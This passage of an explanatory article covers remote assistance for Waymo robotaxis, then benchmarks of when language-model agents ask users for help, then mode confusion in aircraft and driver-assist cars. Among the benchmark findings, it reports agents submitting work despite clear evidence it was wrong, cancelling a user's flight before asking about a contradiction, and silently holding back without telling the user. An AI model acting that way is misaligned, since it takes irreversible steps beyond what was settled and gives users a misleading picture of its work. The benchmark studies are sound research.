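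A car's sensors are better at catching some kinds of bad advice than others. If an agent proposes a path through a parked van, the sensors can detect the van and the software can reject the path. But when a car asks what something means, such as which lane the cones close or whether a light counts as a stop signal, it's usually because its sensors haven't settled the matter, so it has much less evidence to contradict the answer. Passing the bus was physically possible, and Waymo pointed out in its recall report that the cars' systems for avoiding people and collisions kept working in the earlier incidents. Those systems protect a child whom the car can detect in time, but the law requires drivers to stop because a child may step out too late for that.

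A correct answer can also go out of date quickly. An agent might correctly report that a bus's signals are off, and the bus driver might switch them on a second later. The software can label each answer with the time of the image it describes, and check for changes immediately before the car moves.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office reported the results on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven use remote assistance, and none disclosed how often its staff help the cars.

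The companies were more forthcoming about delays, though Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for these either.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

A dash means that Markey's office published no figure. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Several companies answered that a car which can't reach an agent in time will bring itself to a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road. Markey's office replied that this assumes the car can reach that condition without help. Events in San Francisco give some support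 to that doubt, although the problem there was slow answers, not necessarily a lost connection.

All seven companies also assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance "that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said only that its system can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate". Markey's office cited the Austin case against these assurances, which is fair for Waymo, but the case didn't involve the other six companies. One incident also doesn't show how often cars follow bad advice, though it does disprove any claim that the car's own judgement always catches a wrong answer.

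The office also asked whether the Austin agent held a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. Neither explanation looks likely. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's only agents without US licences are abroad, where they need only a local one. The car had stopped, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so pictures a few tenths of a second old would have shown the same scene. Licensing could still matter in other cases, since half of Waymo's agents may never have taken a test on American road rules.

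The most important missing figure is how often cars ask for help, but a single rate would be hard to interpret. A car may ask rarely because it drives well, or because it doesn't notice its mistakes. Companies could also count requests differently. Waymo's cars often resolve a question before anyone answers, and another company might leave those questions out. To judge remote assistance, a regulator would also need to know how long cars wait, how often agents answer wrongly and how often the software overrides their answers. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate. He also plans legislation that would set standards for agents' location and qualifications, for delays and for reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

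### Whether the remote staff are drivers

Waymo says its agents give advice and do not drive. Agents in its US-based response team can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but Waymo told Markey they had never done so outside training. Tesla told him its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. This counts as remote driving under SAE International's definitions, so the dispute is about staff who only answer questions.

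Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, considers remote staff to be drivers in a real sense. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, because recognising the colour is part of driving. He adds that this situation occurred in a reported Waymo mishap. Waymo describes an agent's reply as just one additional input to the system. Koopman answers that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer, and nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving.

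The pedal comparison goes a little too far, because a driver can keep adjusting the pedal and see the effect, while an agent sends an answer that the software may reject. But in Austin, the answer set the car moving. Although the software could have rejected it, the agent in Michigan made the decisive judgement about the bus.

Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help, then returns to Level 4. The Level 2 label fits badly, because a Level 2 driver must supervise throughout and be ready to brake. Waymo's agents join only when a car asks and have no brake pedal. If the car did need Level 2 supervision during those seconds, nobody would be providing it.

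If remote agents count as drivers, states could require them to hold particular licences, and courts would have to decide who is responsible for a mistake made in another country. Koopman thinks the most important question is how safe the car and its remote staff are together. Regulators could test that combination, including the queue and the wording of the questions, without first deciding what to call the staff.

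### Closed lanes and police officers: the November 2026 recalls

In both the San Francisco and Austin cases, the cars asked remote staff for help. In November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls over situations in which its cars may not have detected that they needed to ask.

One concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver would assume that an officer hidden behind a passing truck was still directing traffic. The car's software may have stopped applying the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, though Waymo's public statement doesn't include that detail. Waymo completed a software update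 for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

The other recall concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. Waymo counted eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes two events that led California's Department of Motor Vehicles to bar Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. After the ban, Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it announced the recall.

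Claims Journal and Potter mention no request for help in any of these incidents. This doesn't prove that the cars never asked, but an earlier recall for similar behaviour also suggests they didn't. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July, attributes the fault to cars that failed to recognise a construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. If a car doesn't recognise the zone, nothing prompts it to ask about it, so the failure is silent. A car that recognises the zone but ranks it below another hazard may also be too confident in its choice to ask.

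In Waymo's example of a good request, a car finds an odd arrangement of cones and asks which lane they close. The motorway incidents involved similar scenes, so the company already had people and tools for answering the question. A car that asked would still have needed to slow down while it waited, because at 65 mph it would cover about 145 metres in five seconds.

Extra remote agents would not help a car that sends no request. The car has to detect the hazard itself or get outside information about it, such as a reliable live map of lane closures. California's regulator requires Waymo to demonstrate that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to the state's freeways.

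## How language-model agents ask their users

Waymo's remote staff could have told a car which freeway lane was closed, but only if the car had detected that it needed help. Language-model agents also have difficulty detecting when they need to ask their users for help. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as fixing software or planning deliveries.

### A tool call or a stop in the work

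The model works in a loop. It writes an action, such as opening a file or querying a database. A program called the harness carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next action. The model can ask a clarifying question as one of these actions by calling a tool with the question as text, and the harness returns the user's answer as the result. The model can also end its turn with a question and wait for a reply.

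Permission prompts look similar to clarifying questions but have a different trigger. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page, Anthropic's coding agent needs permission to run commands and edit files. The harness shows these prompts because of a fixed rule, even if the model is certain, whereas a clarifying question appears only if the model notices that it lacks something. Users can turn the prompts off, which leaves the agent's own questions as the main requests for help they receive.

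An agent can usually wait for an answer, but *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that asking still interrupts the user and delays the work, and that asking too often reduces the user's trust.

### Why an early guess becomes expensive

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it detects that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. One question at the second action would have avoided the wasted work.

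To measure this effect, the researchers removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a set point in the agent's run. They disabled the agent's tool for asking questions so that only the timing varied. The table shows how often agents completed short tasks that used outside services, counting a task as complete if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent got the information | Goal was missing | Data source was missing |
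|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The researchers explain the decline by how much of the work already depends on the missing fact. If C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on it, then

value of an answer now ≤ value of an answer at the start × (1 − C).

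A goal shapes almost every action, so C rises quickly. A data source affects only the steps that use it, and the agent can sometimes find the right source by searching.

These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the way through" means the first or second action. For work this short, the agent should settle the goal before it starts. The pattern was weaker on other kinds of tasks. On code-repair tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% if they never learned it. Agents can often rewrite wrong code easily, which may be why late answers still helped. On simulated office tasks, when an agent learned a missing goal made no reliable difference to its success, partly because agents rarely succeeded even with full information.

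The researchers also ran 300 office-task sessions in which agents were free to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both models that asked did so much later than the best time to ask about a goal. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Why Claude Code stops

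Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code's questions with users' interruptions across 500,000 interactive sessions from everyday use. It also sorted the reasons for stopping in samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks something, or the user interrupts.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
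|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain technical background it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
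| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Agents asked for a decision in 46% of the stops, either by offering a choice or by seeking approval. They asked for test results, details or credentials in another 46%. Research on clarifying questions mostly concerns vague or incomplete requests from users, which caused only 13% of the stops.

Summaries of the study easily confuse two of its comparisons:

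- **Complex tasks against simple ones.** Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.
- **Questions against interruptions.** On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asks more than twice as often as users interrupt it. Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study, gives the rates as 16.4% and 7.1% of turns.

Claude asks more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But part of the difference could arise because complex tasks have longer turns. An agent with a fixed 1% chance of asking at each action would ask in about 10% of ten-action turns and 18% of twenty-action turns, regardless of how sure it was. Whether Claude stops to ask more often than users interrupt it depends partly on how closely users are watching.

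Neither comparison measures whether the questions were useful. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as planning mode may affect the figures. Claude also classified the reasons, and the researchers could not read the sessions to check because of privacy constraints.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply context or correct something, and a well-timed question could have prevented some of those interruptions. Errors that users didn't notice wouldn't appear in either list.

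### HiL-Bench: agents that must find the gaps

To find out whether an agent asks when it should, researchers need to know what information is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 tasks and had experts plant three to five gaps in each. Half of the tasks involve changing software. The other half involve turning a plain-English question into SQL, a language for querying databases. There are three kinds of gap:

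- **Missing information (42%).** A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is.
- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A question asks about countries in the Middle East, and people draw up that list differently.
- **Contradictory information (22%).** A question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

Many gaps in a request become visible only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in SQL tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request and a tool for asking questions. This limits the advice to ask early, because an agent can check the goal at the start but can't yet know most of what else it will need.

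When the agent asks a question, a separate language model compares it with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise it receives the words "irrelevant question". The researchers score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

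Suppose an agent resolves four of a task's five gaps, so its recall is 80%. If it asked 50 questions to do so, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it asked only six, its precision is 67% and its Ask-F1 is 73%. An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything, or by asking one useful question and guessing the rest.

The table compares agents that received all the missing information at the start with agents that had to decide when to ask. A pass means at least one of three attempts succeeded.

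| Tasks and model | Passed with full information | Passed when deciding when to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| SQL, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
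| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average, although a typical task had nearly four gaps. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but only about a third were relevant. Claude asked more than four questions per task in both domains. But in 8 of the 20 SQL failures that the researchers attributed to pursuing the wrong objective, it submitted work despite clear evidence that the work was wrong, instead of asking for help.

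All the models did worse on software. Trinh and colleagues suggest that extensive knowledge of ordinary programming practice leads models to fill gaps with the usual solution, even when the project needs something else.

### Ask2Decide: which facts are worth a question

Some missing facts wouldn't change an agent's plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that measures how much each missing fact could change the plan. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and out-of-date records, while an operator, usually another language model, has the current facts. Optimisation software can work out the best plan with or without each fact.

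A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a fact is its minimax regret:

value of a fact = the smallest, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true).

The agent has to choose one plan without knowing whether the fact is true, and it picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad.

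Suppose an agent has to plan a morning's rides for two vehicles over the shortest total distance. Its records list 11:40 as the time vehicle 1 must be back at the depot, but today the vehicle must return by 10:00. The shortest plan covers 100 km with the recorded deadline and 135.3 km with the earlier one. These distances are invented to match the benchmark's value for this fact.

| Plan | Loss if 11:40 is right | Loss if 10:00 is right | Worse of the two |
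|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km, vehicle 1 back after 10:00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 135.3 km, vehicle 1 back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0 | 0.353 |

The longer plan is safer, and its worst loss is 0.353, so asking when vehicle 1 has to return has a value of 0.353. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40. Asking about this has a value of zero, because the same plan is best whether or not it is true. Tang and colleagues use the term "twin" for such a fact, which sounds as important as the first but doesn't affect which plan is best. An agent that asks about every return time learns both facts, while one that examines its plan asks only about vehicle 1.

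A fact's value also depends on what else the agent knows. The value of the early return falls to 0.007 once the agent has learned all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride has no value on its own, but is worth 0.141 once the agent knows the rest. A fixed list of important questions would therefore miss some of the useful ones.

Unlike the cost-of-asking rule, minimax regret doesn't require a probability, which helps when an agent doesn't know how often return times change. But it overvalues unlikely facts. If the chance of an early return is 1%, the agent can choose the short plan and expect a loss of 0.01. Even at the worst probability, about 26%, the expected loss from not knowing is 0.26 rather than 0.353.

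Tang and colleagues tested four models, three of them "Flash" models, a label that makers usually give to faster and cheaper versions.

| Model | First plan impossible to carry out | Learned facts that mattered | Learned twins | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 52% | 41% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 39% | 32% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 43% | 38% | 5.9 |
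| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 3% | 0% | 0.6 |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5–28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so most failures came from missing information. But the models learned the useful facts only slightly more often than the twins. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

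After a rejection, the agents could revise their plan twice. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions, cut its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62 this way. Looking only at the final plan can therefore miss poor questioning, and in real work a driver may already have followed the first plan to the wrong place.

### How people answered

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator, in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. The participants saw the hidden facts and whether each plan would work, then replied to the agent in their own words.

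After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, such as a reply saying only that the plan wouldn't work. A standard simulated operator left out the fact in 7% of such replies. Developers who test only with a simulated user could therefore conclude that their agent recovers well from mistakes, when much of that recovery depends on the simulated user volunteering corrections.

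If a dispatcher rejects a route without explanation, the agent should ask about the parts of the plan most likely to be wrong, such as vehicle 1's return time, because "no" alone is not a complete answer. The researchers tested the four models with a second simulated operator they built, which copies people's habits and leaves out the fact that would correct the error 48% of the time.

### Gaps that leave no trace

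An agent can detect an unclear goal more easily than an unstated prohibition, because without a clear goal it can't tell what to produce. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations in 48 tasks, using five models with four harnesses over 20,160 runs. It counted a run as successful only if the agent completed the task and obeyed all of the task's rules.

| What the agent was told | Completed | Obeyed the rules | Both |
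|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| No clear goal or deliverable | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| No mention of the relevant restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

When Huang and colleagues left out the restrictions, agents finished as many tasks as before but broke rules they hadn't been told about. A new employee might do the same, so it would be harsh to count every such case as a failure of the agent. But the finished work could look exactly like a success to the user.

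Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average for the same model, harness and task when the agent had full information. This raised the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the restrictions were missing. Since agents with full information succeeded about three quarters of the time, the smaller gain implies that agents asked a question in only about 4% of the runs with missing restrictions. The estimated gains are optimistic because they assume that one question would elicit everything the agent needed to know.

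How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model, mostly because of one harness, NullClaw. Agents using it asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear tasks, compared with 8.5–10.7% for the other three harnesses. A company that tests a model in one harness and releases it in another may therefore find that the agent asks questions at a very different rate than it did in testing.

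*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should. Each of its 263 pairs of tasks has one version that the agent should carry out and a nearly identical version that it should refuse or ask about. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right.

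In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before asking about the contradiction, so the user had already lost the seat when the question came. An agent can avoid this by checking every step of a request before taking any step it can't undo.

In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it did hold back without clearly refusing or asking anything. This avoids harm, but the user may not realise that the agent is waiting for help. In 74% of failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent carried on even though a tool had already returned the evidence it needed.

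### Do planted gaps and simulated users exaggerate the problem?

Benchmark designers deliberately leave out information that agents need to succeed. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents passed at most 5% of the time without asking, and rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default. This selection produces a large drop in the pass rate, so the informative figure is how much of that drop an agent recovers by asking.

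HiL-Bench also requires an agent to resolve every gap. SQL tasks have four gaps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of them. If it found each gap independently with that probability, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual pass rate of 39.3%. The fall from 90.7% is therefore consistent with an agent that notices most gaps but seldom all of them.

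Pu and colleagues' benchmark is less demanding. When they removed two pieces of information from each task, Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, passed 38.7% of the tasks without asking and 80.6% when it could ask. About a quarter of its incomplete tasks have gaps that agents reliably fill without help. In everyday use, guessing well at such a gap is better than asking the user about it.

Simulated users can also make the problem look worse. In Ask2Decide, the operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "Any other constraints?" yields no information. A real dispatcher would probably mention at least some of the hidden facts. But simulated users can also make the problem look less serious, because they reply at once and don't get tired of questions.

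Tang and colleagues tested this objection most directly, by comparing how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked with people and with the standard simulated operator on 22 tasks.

| Operator | First plan impossible, all facts given | First plan impossible, agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.3% | 32.9% |
| Standard simulated operator | 3.0% | 48.5% |

Missing information raised the failure rate by 27 percentage points with people and by 46 with the simulated operator. The simulation exaggerated the problem considerably, but it was still substantial with real people. The participants weren't professional dispatchers, and the researchers had given them the relevant facts in writing, whereas a busy expert might forget a fact or answer a different question.

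None of these benchmarks shows how often such gaps occur in ordinary work. If, hypothetically, one task in ten had a serious gap and an agent mishandled half of those, 5% of its tasks would go wrong for this reason. The Claude Code study confirms that users leave things out, but it doesn't give a rate that could replace the hypothetical one in ten.

### Training agents to ask

Most agent training rewards finishing the task, so a model that guesses luckily gets the same reward as one that asks a good question. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded the questions themselves. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap deliberately left in the task, and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found, so finding two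 out of four added 0.5.

These numbers set the price of a needless question. In a task with four gaps, a useful question earns 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end. Asking therefore pays if the chance that the question is useful, u, satisfies

0.55u > 0.1(1 − u), or u > 0.15.

A model that learned this perfectly would ask even if five out of six questions were useless. That may suit a coding task where a wrong guess wastes hours, but it would annoy someone who wanted a small change. For such users, a developer could raise the penalty.

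The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks, even though it was not directly rewarded for completing them. Training on SQL tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that it learned something general about recognising missing information, though the researchers tested each domain on only 30 tasks.

Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. Newer models do better on HiL-Bench. In the paper's results for later models, GPT-5.5 had the best overall pass rate (29%) and Ask-F1 (53%). On a newer Scale Labs leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3. Both scores are well above GPT-5.5's figures, whether they are pass rates or Ask-F1s. Some of the gain could come from training on similar tasks, since 200 of the benchmark's 300 tasks are public.

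Newer models are not always better at judging when to ask. In Liu and colleagues' tests, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at carrying out tasks but worse at holding back. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so training on it alone could teach a model to expect gaps everywhere. Adding complete versions of the same tasks, as in Liu and colleagues' pairs, would penalise a model for asking when it already has what it needs.

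## How the user's model comes apart from the machine's

Training an agent to ask better questions helps only if something prompts it to ask. In many driving failures, nothing prompts the software to ask because neither it nor the driver detects that their models conflict. This matters most at Level 2, where the system may never warn the driver.

The two models can differ about four things:

| Conflict about | User's model | Machine's model |
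|---|---|---|
| Which mode is active | The car is steering. | Steering switched off when the driver leaned on the wheel. Only cruise control is on. |
| What the system can do | The car brakes for anything in its lane. | The software has no means of detecting small objects. |
| What is on the road | A bag is lying in the lane. | The lane is clear. |
| What the system is about to do | The car will keep its speed on this empty road. | There may be an obstacle, so the next action is to brake. |

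One incident can involve several of these conflicts. If a driver sees a bag on the road and wrongly assumes that the car has detected it, the driver will soon be wrong about what the car does next too. But the conflicts develop at different speeds. A driver's belief about what the car can do builds up over months and affects every trip, while a belief about which mode the car is in can become wrong within a second.

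### Pilots who lost track of the mode

This kind of analysis began in aviation. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how airline pilots work with the flight management system, which can fly an aircraft along a programmed route from take-off to landing.

Psychologists already knew of mode errors, mostly from simple devices such as word processors, where the same key does different things in different modes. Such a device changes mode only when the user tells it to, so the user has to do something for the error to matter. An airliner's automation can also change mode on its own, when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or to stop the pilot from flying at an unsafe speed. A pilot who has lost track of the mode can then get into trouble by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods therefore wrote about mode awareness, the ability to follow and anticipate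 the automation's behavior.

In a 1990 crash at Bangalore, one of the cases Sarter and Woods describe, the pilot had put the aircraft into "open descent" mode without realising it. In that mode, the engines go to idle, and the automation holds the chosen speed by pointing the nose down and ignores any altitude limits in the flight plan. One of at least three ways to enter the mode is to select a lower altitude while the aircraft is within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know the aircraft was that close, and so had no reason to expect a mode change or check for one. The crew found out ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

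Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had experience on the Boeing 737-300, and six were finishing their training on it. Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting it, and one of the four who did thought of it only as standard procedure. Later in the flight, the researchers cut the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display where the indicators had disappeared.

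The throttle test has a weakness, since the pilots described what they would do and some later said they could have held the levers back by hand. But a few who had missed the step could explain the throttle's modes correctly afterwards. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, which people can recite but don't use when they need it.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how a flight crew's understanding of the automation can drift from its actual state without the crew noticing from the displays. The crew usually finds out when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. They call this an automation surprise. It is most likely when the automation acts without a recent instruction, the crew's understanding has gaps, and the feedback about what the automation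 is doing is weak. All three conditions can also occur in a car, whose driver has usually had no training on its automation.

### When the steering stops and the cruise control continues

Tesla's Autopilot has one function that controls the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front, and another, Autosteer, that keeps the car in its lane. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the speed control stayed on.

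NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) counts 111 crashes in which drivers apparently cancelled Autopilot's steering this way by accident and the car left the road. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 55 of them in detail. In 43 of those, the driver overrode the steering less than five seconds before the crash. Five seconds is little time even for a driver who gets a clear takeover request, and a driver who doesn't know they have overridden the steering must first notice that the car is drifting.

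In the other Level 2 cars that NHTSA tested, lane centring resumed by itself after the driver steered for a moment. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off. A driver used to one of the other cars could therefore reasonably, but wrongly, expect a Tesla to resume steering assistance after a small correction.

Drivers can lose track of which mode the car is in even when they changed it themselves. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience in a Tesla* includes a conversation in which an experimenter told a driver to turn Autopilot back on, when the driver had thought it was already on. A passenger asked whether Autopilot had just steered them through a twisty stretch of road, and the driver decided it probably hadn't.

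Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, surveyed 838 licensed drivers online, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. About half had used adaptive cruise control, which, unlike ordinary cruise control, keeps a distance from the car in front, and a third had used lane-keeping assistance. The researchers asked who would mainly do each part of the driving after the driver of a Level 2 car touched one of the controls.

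| What the driver does | Said the driver would then steer | Said the driver would then control speed |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 77% | 87% |
| Turns the wheel | 94% | 46% |
| Presses the accelerator | 44% | 86% |

Kim and colleagues compared these answers with the owner's manuals of nine brands. Braking switched off the cruise control in all nine, as most people expected. Turning the wheel left it on in all nine, so nearly half the respondents were wrong about who would control the speed. Although people disagreed with one another, fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know".

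Some questions have different correct answers for different cars. Turning the wheel switched off lane keeping in only five of the nine brands, and the brands also differed in what the brake pedal switched off. A driver who understands one car correctly can therefore be wrong about another. This is a particular problem for people who rent or share cars, as about a quarter of the respondents had done.

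After the driver braked, 48% of respondents thought that a Level 3 car would still be steering, compared with 23% for a Level 2 car. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the steering stays on if the driver brakes without holding the wheel, so about half of the respondents would be wrong in a car built to that rule. They understood takeover requests much better. Over 90% said that the driver would then be responsible for steering, speed and distance.

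The survey may exaggerate the confusion, because drivers who keep their hands on the wheel can reasonably say that they are "mainly" steering even while the assistance is on. It also measures only what people know when asked. Nearly all respondents knew that turning the wheel makes the driver responsible for steering, yet NHTSA found 111 crashes in which drivers apparently didn't realise this had happened. A driver can know the rule and still not notice turning the wheel far enough for it to apply.

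### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Checking that drivers are watching the road might catch such mistakes. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether drivers who are watching will act when the car doesn't.

Their 106 participants all worked for Volvo Cars, but none developed automated driving or worked as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h on a test track near Gothenburg. After the XC90 had driven nearly faultlessly for 30 minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed an obstacle about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The obstacle was either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable replica of a stationary car. Drivers had also been able to see it briefly from a bend several seconds earlier.

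In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people that they would ride in a self-driving car and should supervise it. The car braked by itself for an obstacle, and only one driver began to steer before it braked. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once during the drive. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, because the car neither braked nor warned them. Sixteen had read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their duty to supervise. Sixty had received half an hour of training, usually between a day and two weeks before the drive. These 60 were told that the car didn't detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. All 76 got a reminder if they looked away too much, and 30 also got one if they took their hands off the wheel for more than five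 seconds.

| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Training | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| Training | Eyes | Car | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Car | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| All | | | 21 of 76 (28%) |

The reminders worked as designed. Between 10 and 15 seconds before reaching the obstacle, these drivers were watching the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. But more than a quarter of them still hit the obstacle. Of the nine drivers who crashed in the groups with hand reminders, seven had their hands on the wheel.

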